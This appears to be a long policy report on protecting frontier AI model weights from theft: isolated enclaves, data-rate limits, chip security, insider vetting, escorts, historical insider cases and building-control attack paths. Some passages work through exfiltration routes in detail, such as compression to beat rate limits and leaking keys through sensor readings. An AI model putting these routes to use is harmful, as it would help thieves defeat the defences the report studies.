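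Cables that carry data out of the Red Zone from the machines that hold the weights run through hardened conduit with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic. Links between sites also pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

These measures make sense against a spy with a badge, a microphone or an antenna, but it is less clear how well they suit a data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* mainly finds that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that ICD 705 may need an update and extra rules for AI sites. They leave open whether the machines with the weights need their own racks, room or building, a choice that could greatly change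 the cost of a large site. They also ask whether letting a company certify its own building provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Repairs are another difficulty. Hardware in modern AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US standards institute NIST. Many of those failures will require a technician to bring a spare part through the interlocking doors.

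### A limit on how fast data can leave

The innermost layer is the "Weight Enclave", the zone where the weights are in use. The network around it has no connection to the outside world, and the enclave connects to that network only through a narrow managed link. The enclave contains only software that needs direct access to the weights, and the company must test and sign each program before it can run there.

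Hardware limits how much data can leave over the link each second. Attackers can find flaws in software controls, as Mythos did in sensitive government systems, but the hardware limit still works after the software fails.

Thiergart and colleagues set no figure and tell companies to choose one to suit the size of their model. A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second

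8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief could copy the weights in an afternoon over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take three months and fill the whole link, and the people who normally use it would probably notice. A thief who used only 1% of the link to avoid being noticed would need about 25 years.

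With a limit of one megabit a second, even slow detection helps. Fireworks AI took about a month to establish that intruders had reached models on its systems. At that rate, intruders could copy only a third of the file in a month.

The slow link can still do useful work, because text is small. At about four bytes a token, it carries

1,000,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 4 ≈ 31,000 tokens a second,

which is enough for about 600 people to receive answers at the same time, at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a research laboratory, but not a public chatbot with millions of users. The laboratory can make the link go further by keeping the model's written-out reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the answer, or by summarising results before they leave.

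Compression weakens the limit. The calculation assumes one byte per parameter, but a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers often round parameters to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, and that alone would cut the copying time from 93 days to 46. If a thief could shrink the file tenfold, copying it would take about nine days. To get back to 93 days, the company would have to lower the limit to a tenth of a megabit a second, which would support about 60 simultaneous users instead of 600.

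The company should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want, which is hard to know in advance. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they list the right threshold among their open questions. The limit doesn't protect a training method of a few lines, which would get out in less than a second.

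The same limit makes it hard to train a model across several sites. Companies do this partly because a single site may lack the power or cooling for a very large training run. Microsoft, for example, has connected data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, and a full update can be as large as the weights themselves. Suppose that two sites exchange a one-terabyte update every ten seconds:

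8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10 seconds = 800 gigabits a second,

or 800,000 times the one-megabit limit. Engineers can make the updates smaller and less frequent, but probably not by that much. A link this fast could also carry away the whole model in ten seconds.

The draft therefore keeps each enclave in a single facility and bans direct network links between enclaves. Transfers above the limit must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train under this rule by swapping drives once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. They also ask for other ideas. If nobody finds a workable method, a company that wants this protection during training will need enough power for the entire run in one place.

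### What the chips have to do

A company can encrypt weights on a drive or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. AI data centres use specialised chips called accelerators for this work. An accelerator normally takes its orders from an ordinary computer, the host, which runs a lot of complicated software. The draft standard assumes that an attacker may have taken over the host, so the accelerator has to protect the weights on its own. It needs to do four things:

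- Hold its own keys in a part of the chip that the host cannot read. One key, built in at the factory, lets the accelerator prove to other machines which chip it is and what software it is running.
- Run only signed code, both when it starts up and whenever a program touches the weights.
- Keep the host out of the memory that holds the weights, with a setting that the host cannot change. Data on the connections between accelerators has to be encrypted as well.
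- Resist physical tampering, for instance by erasing sensitive data when it detects an attempt.

Confidential computing, one of the measures RAND called urgent in 2024, already does part of this. In a paper on its use with AI, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic distinguish between protecting the customer's data and protecting the company's model. Irregular explains that the chip works on unencrypted data and weights inside a sealed environment that outsiders cannot see into. The environment also proves to outsiders which code it is running.

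Thiergart and colleagues find three security gaps in the chips on sale in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection and code checking depend on a secure area in the host's processor, so a flaw there could also expose the accelerator. The makers' security promises exclude physical attacks, which a state would consider. The chips also cannot stop a "composition attack", in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

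The last gap has two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, makes the accelerator check the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. It also leaves the host's processor out of the trusted part of the system, which would close the first gap. Alternatively, a company could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks data. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software would be harder to write.

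A company that uses several kinds of chip has to solve these problems for each of them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, compared the main types and reported that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs as well as on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, so its weights are only as safe as the least secure of these chips.

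Newer chips may have narrowed some of the gaps since then, but there appears to be no public evidence that any accelerator on sale in late 2026 meets all of the draft's requirements. Protection against physical attack will probably take longest, because most customers trust the buildings that house their chips and have little reason to pay for this protection.

The government has some security technology that is better than what companies can buy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. He notes that officials have sometimes refused to share anti-tamper methods because they are sensitive, and he wants agencies to license or release what they can. The strongest network encryption devices are also available only to the government and its contractors. A company that builds an SL5 site without government help therefore has to defend against the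 most capable attackers with weaker equipment than the government has.

None of these features helps if somebody alters the chip at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues recommend lists of approved manufacturers, X-ray inspection of critical parts and electrical tests. These checks catch counterfeits well, but a small deliberate change among billions of transistors is much harder to find.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the Commerce Department map where data-centre components come from and use trade rules to discourage buying them from China. That would reduce the risk, but slowly. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other protections would have to compensate.

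### What is being built

In 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* concluded that neither existing data centres nor the AI laboratories could stop a capable state from stealing weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Nevo agrees that no existing facility can make full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states.

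The clearest building activity is in clouds for secret government work. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 Amazon launched a Secret Cloud in which private companies can do classified work. Amazon also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, which are discounts on computing, not money for secure buildings. The CoreWeave and Leidos cloud that Constantin describes, announced a month later, would also be in accredited data centres, as would the training sites in the Pentagon plan reported by The Decoder.

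SCIF accreditation alone doesn't show that these projects meet SL5. It covers the building and how people use it, not whether the accelerators can protect weights from a hostile host or whether a physical limit prevents a terabyte of data from leaving. An accredited site may have some of these protections anyway, but it's not clear from the public descriptions.

An official standard is at an early stage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, responded in July 2026 with the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for public comment until 25 September. It covers only the computing environment. A related effort is meant to cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. The draft notes that some high-security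 sites can limit the speed of their incoming and outgoing connections, but it doesn't include a recommended limit.

The White House memorandum gave agencies 90 days to plan high-security AI computing facilities. That deadline passed in early September, and no plan appears to be public. No American procurement rule appears to require SL5 either, although the memorandum's classified annex could contain such a rule.

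In Nevo's outline of a serious government programme, officials would first study whether existing government or commercial sites could be adapted. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would then pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them from scratch. If those worked, the government would build full-scale facilities with private partners, own them and have them run much like the national laboratories. Nevo estimates that this last stage would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

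Anthropic has published the most specific recent progress among the companies, but its October prototype tested the network side of an SL5 facility more than the building.

### Whether this is possible by 2028 or 2029

People give different answers partly because they have different facilities in mind. RAND's claim that proven technology is enough rests on a design for a site that only runs finished models. The design strictly separates the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components work as intended. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants work on detailed designs and prototypes to begin.

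A site meant to withstand a state would be inconvenient to use. A presentation by Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, lists the compromises that planners chose. Users accept delays and interruptions, the software stays fixed, and the site has no networking. Few people work on site, and guards restrict what comes in. An intelligence agency that wants answers to a few hard questions each day could tolerate these limits, but researchers who change their code every hour couldn't.

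Comer, who works at RAND, and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They would design the building around one narrow job and leave out every feature the job doesn't need. Thiergart and colleagues write their standard as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, partly because many organisations already use it. They too keep software to a minimum in the innermost zone, the Weight Enclave. The two designs differ in the large isolated network around it, where Thiergart and colleagues would still let researchers and AI models write and run new code. Comer and Young have the stronger security argument, because every additional feature gives an attacker something else to try, but a company that trains frontier models needs much of the flexibility that such a network allows.

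Training is therefore harder to secure, and how long that takes may depend on the chips. New hardware security features take years to develop, and a company that wants them has to persuade the chip maker before the design is final. A request made in late 2026 might come too late to change the chips in a data centre that opens in 2028. The SL5 draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

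Thiergart said in 2025 that the necessary work had to happen within one to two years and that the industry was "probably about three years late". In March 2026 her Task Force was still aiming for 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Task Force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, cites predictions that AI could advance towards AGI within one to three years. If those predictions are right, the most valuable weights may exist before the building meant to protect them is ready.

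Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 need not slow research, because a country can develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. The argument is mostly right about preparation. Designing a better chip or building a secure hall does not delay researchers at other sites, though it does take money and engineers that a company could use for research.

Once the measures were switched on, nobody could write and run code interactively inside the Weight Enclave, because every program would need testing and a signature first. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so their experiments would have to go through this process. Much of their work aims to make AI safer, and it could slow down more than work on new products, whose developers can often use the model through the narrow link.

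To limit the damage, the draft would let researchers and AI models test new code in confined environments outside the enclave. Nobody knows yet how much research can move there. More tests like the one Anthropic ran on its prototype, ideally at other companies, would be more useful than arguing further about the general principle.

On this evidence, a government could probably have a small SL5 site for running finished models by 2028 or 2029 if it started soon. A full training complex by then looks unlikely, unless chip makers have already made good progress on features they haven't announced. Nevo suggests that the small sites could also be used in an emergency to secure a model found to be dangerous after training. Moving the model there would help prevent later thefts, but a spy could already have copied the weights from the less secure building where the company trained it.

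## Whether researchers, cleaners and repair crews can be kept from taking them

Even a small site that only runs finished models needs people inside to clean and to replace failed chips. A hardware limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a model out on a drive. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a place or system, including both cleaners and the chief scientist. What each insider could take depends on what their job lets them reach.

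- Researchers with access to the weights can copy the file, unless software prevents it, or run the model for their own purposes. Nobody finds it odd that they are at the keyboard.
- Cleared contractors have passed a government background check. They may be electricians, labourers or administrators, and they can often work near secret things without an escort.
- Cleaners and guards enter the rooms but have no account on the systems. Guards may also control the keys and cameras.
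- Visiting technicians, often from a chip maker or a maintenance company, open the machines and carry parts in and out. Engineers who service equipment from a distance need different controls, because they never enter the building.

Security planners think first of researchers because they can do the most damage, but cleaners and technicians are easier to overlook. They often come at night or at weekends, when few employees are around to notice someone behind a rack. The laboratory may hire a building manager who hires a cleaning company that hires the cleaner, so nobody at the laboratory knows who will turn up. People seldom question a stranger who carries a mop or a toolbox and seems to know the way.

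A cleaner without a password could still attack a computer by plugging in a malicious cable. RAND's list of attacks includes a $180 cable that can give an attacker full control of a device. In a shielded hall with no outside network, a planted device would have difficulty sending data out, so the cleaner would probably have to come back and collect it. Guards would then have a second chance to find it, but only if they check people on the way out as well as on the way in.

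### Escorts, and what to do before the cleaner arrives

The basic American rule, which Thiergart and colleagues quote in full in their SL5 draft, is control PE-2(3) in the security catalogue of the standards institute NIST. An organisation using it lets people in alone only if they hold, for example, a clearance for all the information in the system. Everybody else needs an escort, whether they are a cleaner or an analyst cleared for nine of the ten secrets in the room.

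Under the ICD 705 rules for SCIFs, an escort who knows the room's procedures must stay at all times with anyone who isn't cleared for it. Before the visitor enters, staff ordinarily lock papers away, switch off screens and stop talking about work.

Companies that hold government secrets on their own premises follow the US industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which leaves more to judgement. A company has to escort uncleared people where it can't otherwise keep them from seeing or hearing something secret. People who work in a restricted area are responsible for challenging anyone who may not belong there. Companies must also request no more clearances than they need, so a company can't properly clear its whole cleaning crew just to save on escorts.

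The Energy Department's nuclear sites sometimes give manual workers security clearances instead. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a labourer who helped take apart an old uranium plant held one because the scrap itself was secret. This is often the only practical choice when the job is to handle secret objects, but it means nobody watches the workers.

Preparing a room is much harder in an AI data centre than in an office, because staff can't put away weights that are running on thousands of chips. They can lock the racks, cover the sockets and keep screens out of the hall, which probably stops most of what a cleaner could do in a few minutes. These measures don't help against a technician, because a technician has to open the rack to work on it.

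NIST's separate control for maintenance staff, MA-5, requires an organisation to keep a list of authorised maintenance workers, check the authorisation of those who will work without an escort, and appoint supervisors for the others. Supervisors must have permission to be in the room and the technical competence to judge the work. A guard can see whether a cleaner opens a cabinet but probably can't tell whether a technician has fitted the right part inside it. A stricter version of the control, for technicians without clearance, also requires staff to wipe the machine's working memory and remove or disconnect its drives before the repair.

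### Five levels of vetting

Thiergart and colleagues build on these rules but replace the government's clearance with the company's own. They sort every job into one of five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close it brings someone to the protected models and the systems around them. SenL-5 is for custodians, who handle the weights directly.

| Level | Examples of what applies |
|---|---|
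| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks; account audits |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the applicant and referees; duty to report travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most closely held systems; special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

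Applicants at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", named after the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A spy could do a great deal in 13 months, so the monitoring between checks matters more.

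A company also lacks the government's criminal penalties for lying. In June 2026 a federal judge sentenced Portia Anyamba, a former employee of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. She had pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of South Africa and to making false statements in her clearance application (Department of Justice, *Former Oak Ridge National Laboratory Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison*, 2026). An applicant who lies on a private questionnaire risks losing her job and perhaps being sued, but normally not being prosecuted for deceiving the government.

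### The two-person rule and the cost of escorts

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company's vetting can catch a well-prepared spy, so they add a two-person rule to it. Two authorised people have to be present at all times in the Red Zone around the protected systems. Two people also have to approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. Software can enforce the approval by splitting a key in two, so that neither half works alone.

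The invented figure used earlier, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a foreign service recruits any given person, shows why this helps. With 30 custodians, the chance that it recruits at least one is about 3%. The chance that it recruits at least two is

1 − 0.999^30 − 30 × 0.001 × 0.999^29 ≈ 0.04%,

or about seventy times lower. The two spies would then have to work the same shift. The calculation assumes that each recruitment is independent, which is generous, since a service that has recruited one custodian can ask him which colleague has debts. NIST's advice to rotate the pairs makes collusion harder. The rule also protects only actions that need two people. One researcher can still describe a training method to a friend over dinner.

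The draft's escort rule is stricter than the rules for most secret buildings. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and the two-person rule still applies to them. Vendors and SenL-4 employees need a continuous escort by someone at SenL-5, and the company logs everything they do there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cleaners spend three hours a night in one hall and that two SenL-5 employees watch them:

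2 escorts × 3 hours × 365 nights = 2,190 escort hours a year.

If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the escorts' hours add up to about 1.2 jobs, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford. But the two escorts could clean the hall themselves in the same number of hours, and then no outsider would have to enter. Escorts who also had to clean might not stay in the job for long.

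Repairs are a bigger burden. Hardware in a large AI data centre can fail every hour. If each repair takes an hour, technicians are in the hall around the clock, and so are their escorts:

2 escorts × 24 hours × 365 days = 17,520 escort hours a year,

or nearly ten full-time jobs for one hall. These escorts need technical training too, if they are to notice a wrong part. The company could let failed machines pile up and repair them in batches, at the price of leaving expensive chips idle.

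The main difficulty is probably the number of people who would need clearance, rather than money. Under the draft, an escort must hold the same clearance as a custodian of the weights. A company with 30 custodians might have to give that clearance to ten or twenty more people for each hall, just to watch repairs. A better rule would create a separate clearance that allows escorts in the room but gives them no account on the machines.

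### Four insiders and what stopped them

In autumn 2004 a gang tried to steal £229 million from the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. This is the case most often cited against cleaners, but it turned out to involve a guard. Early accounts blamed small devices that plug into a computer and record what people type. A Register article from April 2005, preserved by Longitude149 (2005), put the price of one at about £20 and reported that many banks were gluing keyboards to their computers. iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* describes one report that cleaners had installed the devices and the official denial that followed.

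Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, later gave his account in The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009). The bank's security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue, had repeatedly let two hackers into the building. When other workers challenged him, he told them the men were there for a card game. The hackers recorded keystrokes with ordinary commercial software, so the glue would not have stopped them.

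Ando reports in *The big heist that came so close* that the hackers brought the software on a USB stick and returned a few days later to collect the usernames and passwords of everybody who had used the infected computers. The cameras recorded only when they sensed movement, according to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, and O'Donoghue had turned down their sensitivity on the trading floor. He also cut the wires on one camera. Others filmed him laughing with the hackers, which undermined his later claim that somebody had threatened his family.

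The gang attempted at least ten transfers, which all failed because they had filled in part of the payment form incorrectly. The bank credited its systems and controls, and its staff did act quickly when they found cut cables on the Monday. But the gang had been at the computers since Friday, and the money might well have been gone by then if they had completed the form correctly. The guard got as far as he did because he could admit visitors, explain their presence to colleagues and adjust the cameras on his own. A two-person rule for visitors would have forced him to find an accomplice.

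A cleaner tried to spy on Benny Gantz when he was Israel's defence minister. Around 31 October 2021 Omri Goren, who cleaned Gantz's home, offered to help Black Shadow, a hacking group linked to Iran. DW's *Cleaner at Israeli minister's home charged with spying* (2021) reports that he sent the hackers photographs of the minister's desk, a property tax receipt and a parcel with an IP address on its label. He also offered to infect the minister's computer with malware. He asked for just $7,000, according to The Media Line. Israeli authorities arrested him on 4 November, before he could install any malware.

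Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, said that security measures in the defence minister's home had kept his cleaner, Goren, from ever seeing classified material, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Defense Minister’s House Cleaner Charged With Espionage for Iran-Linked Hacker Group* (2021). The agency had reason to play down the harm, because it had reportedly never vetted Goren, but the outcome in court fits its account. AFP's *Israeli defence minister's cleaner sentenced for spying attempt* (2022) reports that he confessed to trying to pass on information and got three years in prison. He had five earlier convictions and had served time for offences including bank robbery, so an ordinary criminal-record check would have kept him out of the house, though it would not have stopped a more discreet cleaner with a clean record.

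Roy Lynn Oakley was the labourer at Oak Ridge. SpaceDaily's *Former Employee Pleads Guilty To Leaking Nuclear Secrets* (2009) reports from the plea agreement that his clearance let him handle secret equipment for enriching uranium. His job included escorting other contractors' workers around the site. CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts* calls him a janitor, which makes him sound more like an outsider than he was.

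In 2006 Oakley smuggled out six pieces of hardware that he was supposed to break apart, three of them tubes only four inches long. He telephoned French diplomats in Atlanta, Chicago and Washington, offering to sell the pieces. The French refused and told the FBI, and in January 2007 he handed the pieces to an undercover agent for $200,000. He later accepted a plea deal with a six-year prison sentence.

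No lock, search or escort stopped the parts from leaving the site, and the government might not have learned of the theft if Oakley had found a more willing buyer. An Energy Department manager was therefore generous in claiming, when the charges were announced, that the investigation "demonstrates the strength of our system" (Department of Justice, *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act*, 2007). A worker assigned to destroy an AI laboratory's old drives could likewise carry one out instead, so the laboratory should encrypt every drive and have two people watch the destruction.

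Of the four, only the Google engineer Ding, whose indictment Aschenbrenner quotes, took AI technology. He copied from confidential files on his work laptop, so he didn't need to enter a guarded hall or stay late, and an escort would have seen only a man typing notes.

### Whether cleared people are the bigger danger

O'Donoghue, Oakley and Ding all did damage using authority their employers had given them. Goren, who had no such authority, did not reach any secrets. But four well-known cases can't establish a pattern, particularly when reporters remember the unusual ones.

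PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, has studied Americans who spied from 1947 onwards. In a 2008 study for the centre, Katherine Herbig found that 37% of those who began after 1990 had no clearance to see secrets. That group can include people who had lost their clearances or who passed on what a cleared friend had told them, so the figure does not show how many were cleaners. Cleared people account for most of the known cases, as would be expected, because they have access to the secrets.

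Known cases are the ones that somebody detected, and investigators may find it easier to catch one group than the other. When an analyst downloads a thousand reports, the system can record her name. A cleaner who plants a device leaves no login, and investigators who find stolen data months later may blame hackers abroad. Suppose, with invented rates, that the authorities catch half of all cleared spies but only a fifth of the uncleared ones. For every 100 known cases, the true numbers would be

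63 ÷ 0.5 = 126 cleared spies

37 ÷ 0.2 = 185 uncleared spies,

and the order would be reversed. The bias can also run the other way. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who knew how the bureau looked for spies, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for about two decades. A cleaner would rarely have known how to do that.

Two-thirds of the spies in Herbig's post-1990 group had volunteered. Goren and Oakley also volunteered, and both were caught soon after they contacted strangers. An intelligence service that chooses its own agents, whether cleaners or physicists, and trains them to keep quiet will have fewer of them caught. Herbig's count is therefore a better guide to amateurs than to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

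An uncleared spy also tends to get less, so detection probably doesn't explain everything. A cleaner who steals a password on a badly run network may get a great deal, but in a hall with locked racks, encrypted drives and an escort she gets very little. A researcher with direct access to the weights already has what the spy wants. On this evidence, a laboratory should first fix the easy problems with cleaners by checking records, locking racks and never leaving anyone alone, then put most of its remaining effort into researchers, administrators and guards.

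### What companies disclose about their insiders

Insiders matter even more for models that a company has not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In those weeks no customer could question the model and collect its answers, so a rival service would have needed an insider or a break-in. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, and could misuse them without stealing anything.

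Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors can query each internal model, retrain it or reach its weights. The count should include people who can reach the weights of retired models, which are easy to forget. Companies would also report how they vet people for high-risk jobs, how many they have flagged, and what happened when outside testers acted as insiders working for a foreign state.

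These numbers would help settle the dispute among RAND's experts about whether access has to fall to a few dozen people. However, Delaney and colleagues want companies to give this material only to regulators, in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use it as a guide. That is reasonable for the details of monitoring. A rounded count of the people who can copy the weights would be of little use to a spy and would let outsiders compare companies, so the argument for keeping it confidential is less convincing.

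In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that ASL-3, its security standard for dangerous models, does not cover sophisticated insiders. The company writes that defending against them takes investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Its October prototype of a high-security research system suggests that it is working on this, but a prototype can't replace vetting the people who have access.

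### Vetting and the people it drives away

Researchers who can work almost anywhere may not accept questions about their debts, limits on travel and restrictions on their next job. If the best of them leave for a laboratory with fewer rules, the stricter company loses the people who developed its most valuable methods, and they take their knowledge of those methods with them. The duty to report foreign contacts also falls more heavily on staff with family abroad. An engineer from Shanghai or Tehran has to report a call to her mother, while a colleague born in Ohio may have no foreign contacts to report.

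Turning away foreign-born researchers would exclude many honest people for each spy it kept out, because spying is very rare, even if it is more common among researchers born abroad. Supporters of strict vetting can point to Herbig's study, which found that spies after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. But suppose that a foreign service recruits one American-born researcher in 1,000 and, to be pessimistic, three in 1,000 of those born abroad. A laboratory that turned away 1,000 foreign-born researchers would then lose 997 honest ones to avoid three spies, and it would still employ any American-born researchers the service had recruited. For a laboratory that can't replace its foreign staff, the loss would far outweigh the benefit. American employment law also generally forbids private companies to reject people because of their national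 origin.

It is better to vet heavily only where the job requires it. Under the SL5 draft, most obligations apply only to the upper levels, and new staff can get provisional access before their checks are finished if other controls make up for the missing checks. A company can also look for signs of coercion instead of considering where someone was born. Delaney and colleagues suggest training people to recognise coercion and giving them a confidential way to report it. If the security services visit an engineer's relatives abroad, she is unlikely to tell an employer who will respond by taking away her access.

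Gekker and colleagues want the government to help with vetting, though their experts did not rank this among the top ten priorities. Government checks could also bring back the slow clearances and the preference for citizens that Thiergart wanted to avoid.

The reply works only if few jobs need the highest level, and the draft's wording makes that difficult. Every place where staff can use the SL5 network, including an office in San Francisco, has to be in a Red Zone, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort there. Read literally, these rules require a researcher who only wants to test some code to have either a custodian's clearance or a custodian beside her all day. Thiergart and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they want the network to support rapid experiments. They could keep the escort rule for the halls that hold the weights and let people at SenL-3 or SenL-4 work unescorted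 in the offices, where the software and the narrow link already keep the weights out of reach.

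## Whether building controls and remote maintenance open a way in

Escorts can watch technicians who enter a data centre, but some of the people who keep it running work remotely. The company that made the chillers may read their sensors from another country, and an engineer can restart a crashed server from home. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit outside connections to the network that holds protected models, but the cooling plant, batteries and fire alarm still have to work, and their suppliers often expect a connection to them.

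### What needs looking after

A building management system controls a building's cooling, power, doors and alarms over a network. It consists of ordinary computers and many small controllers attached to pumps, valves and switches. The controllers often stay in service long after their makers stop updating them.

A server usually contains a small management computer called a baseboard management controller. It runs separately from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023). Administrators can use it to recover a failed server without walking to the rack, which is especially useful in a hall with thousands of servers.

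| System | Why somebody outside wants access | The most an intruder could probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | The supplier watches for failing pumps and chillers | An outage |
| Power | Suppliers check batteries and generators; the electricity company manages demand | An outage |
| Fire suppression | The alarm has to reach the fire service; inspectors test it | An outage and an evacuated hall |
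| Door controls | The vendor updates the software | A way into the building |
| Server management computers | The server maker supplies updates and helps with faults | The whole weights file, if there is also a fast way to send it out |

A laboratory can cut all these connections, but its own staff then have to notice a failing pump, carry updates in on a drive and arrange more escorted visits. Alternatively, it can leave the chillers online but on a separate network from the servers. The servers' network is still air-gapped, because nothing connects it to the chillers.

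Engineers have a good reason to connect building controls to the servers' management controllers. Cooling is more efficient when it responds to the heat of the chips, and AI data centres use the management controllers to monitor chip temperatures and power, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. An engineer who feeds those readings into the building management system may also have connected the chiller supplier to the servers that hold the weights. The engineer may see this as an energy-saving measure and never mention it to the security team.

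### A whole file, a key or an outage

An intruder who gets from a chiller to a server with access to the weights can copy the whole file if the way out is fast enough. The hardware limit on the laboratory's official link doesn't slow him down if he leaves through a maintenance connection that nobody counted. Suppose that this connection carries 10 megabits a second, which is slow even for a home:

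8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits a second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days for a one-terabyte file.

At the one-megabit limit used earlier, the same theft would take three months. A laboratory that relies on such a limit therefore has to find every cable and radio link that crosses the boundary, including any that an electrician or alarm company installed.

Some connections are too slow for the file but fast enough for an encryption key. Suppose that 1,000 temperature sensors inside the servers each send a two-byte reading to the building management system once a minute, and that an intruder can replace the readings with stolen data:

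1,000 × 16 bits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 267 bits a second.

At that speed, a 256-bit key would leak in about a second, while the weights would take about 950 years. Replacing every reading would disrupt the cooling, so a careful spy would hide a little data in each reading and wait longer for the key. The key is useful only to somebody who has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps on a drive the laboratory meant to destroy. Researchers have also shown that a compromised computer can leak small amounts of data through the physical effects of its operation, even without a network connection.

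A saboteur doesn't need to get anything out. Suppose that a rack of AI chips gives off 100 kilowatts and that 200 litres of water circulate through its cooling loop. If the chillers stop removing heat while the pumps keep running, the water warms by

100 ÷ (200 × 4.2) ≈ 0.12 °C a second,

since it takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a litre of water by one degree. The temperature rises 20 degrees in under three minutes. Chips normally slow down or switch themselves off before the heat destroys them, so the company would probably lose more time than hardware.

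In October 2023 a contractor upgrading the cooling at an Equinix data centre in Singapore sent a wrong signal that closed some valves. As a result, customers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions. An intruder who controlled the cooling system could cause the same disruption deliberately.

A long training run saves its progress regularly, so a single failure might set it back hours, but repeated failures could set it back weeks. If a rival is four months behind and keeps the leader's main site shut for one month, the lead falls to three months without any theft. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to try to steal powerful models and to stop others from building them, and one aim of their standard is to keep the system available. But their rule that each Weight Enclave must stay in one building makes an outage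 worse, because other sites can't easily take over the run.

Sabotage can also help a thief get inside. A fire alarm empties the hall, may unlock the exits and brings in firefighters nobody has vetted. A broken pump brings in a repair crew, and a spy who works for the repair company might break the pump to get called in.

### The refrigeration contractor

The best-known break-in through a building contractor happened at the American retailer Target in late 2013. Thieves obtained a login belonging to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration company in Pennsylvania, then stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target's tills.

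Fazio said its connection to Target was for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. It said it did not monitor or control Target's cooling remotely, though people often describe the breach as a break-in through the air conditioning. Once inside, the thieves moved from the part of the network that suppliers used to the part that handled card payments. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

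The case is therefore good evidence that supplier accounts can let an intruder in, but only weak evidence that building controls can. A laboratory could take its chillers offline and still be exposed if the chiller company has a login for sending invoices and the invoice system is not separated from the research network. If the research network is air-gapped, the same stolen login should not give a spy access to the weights, although it might reveal which technician will visit and when.

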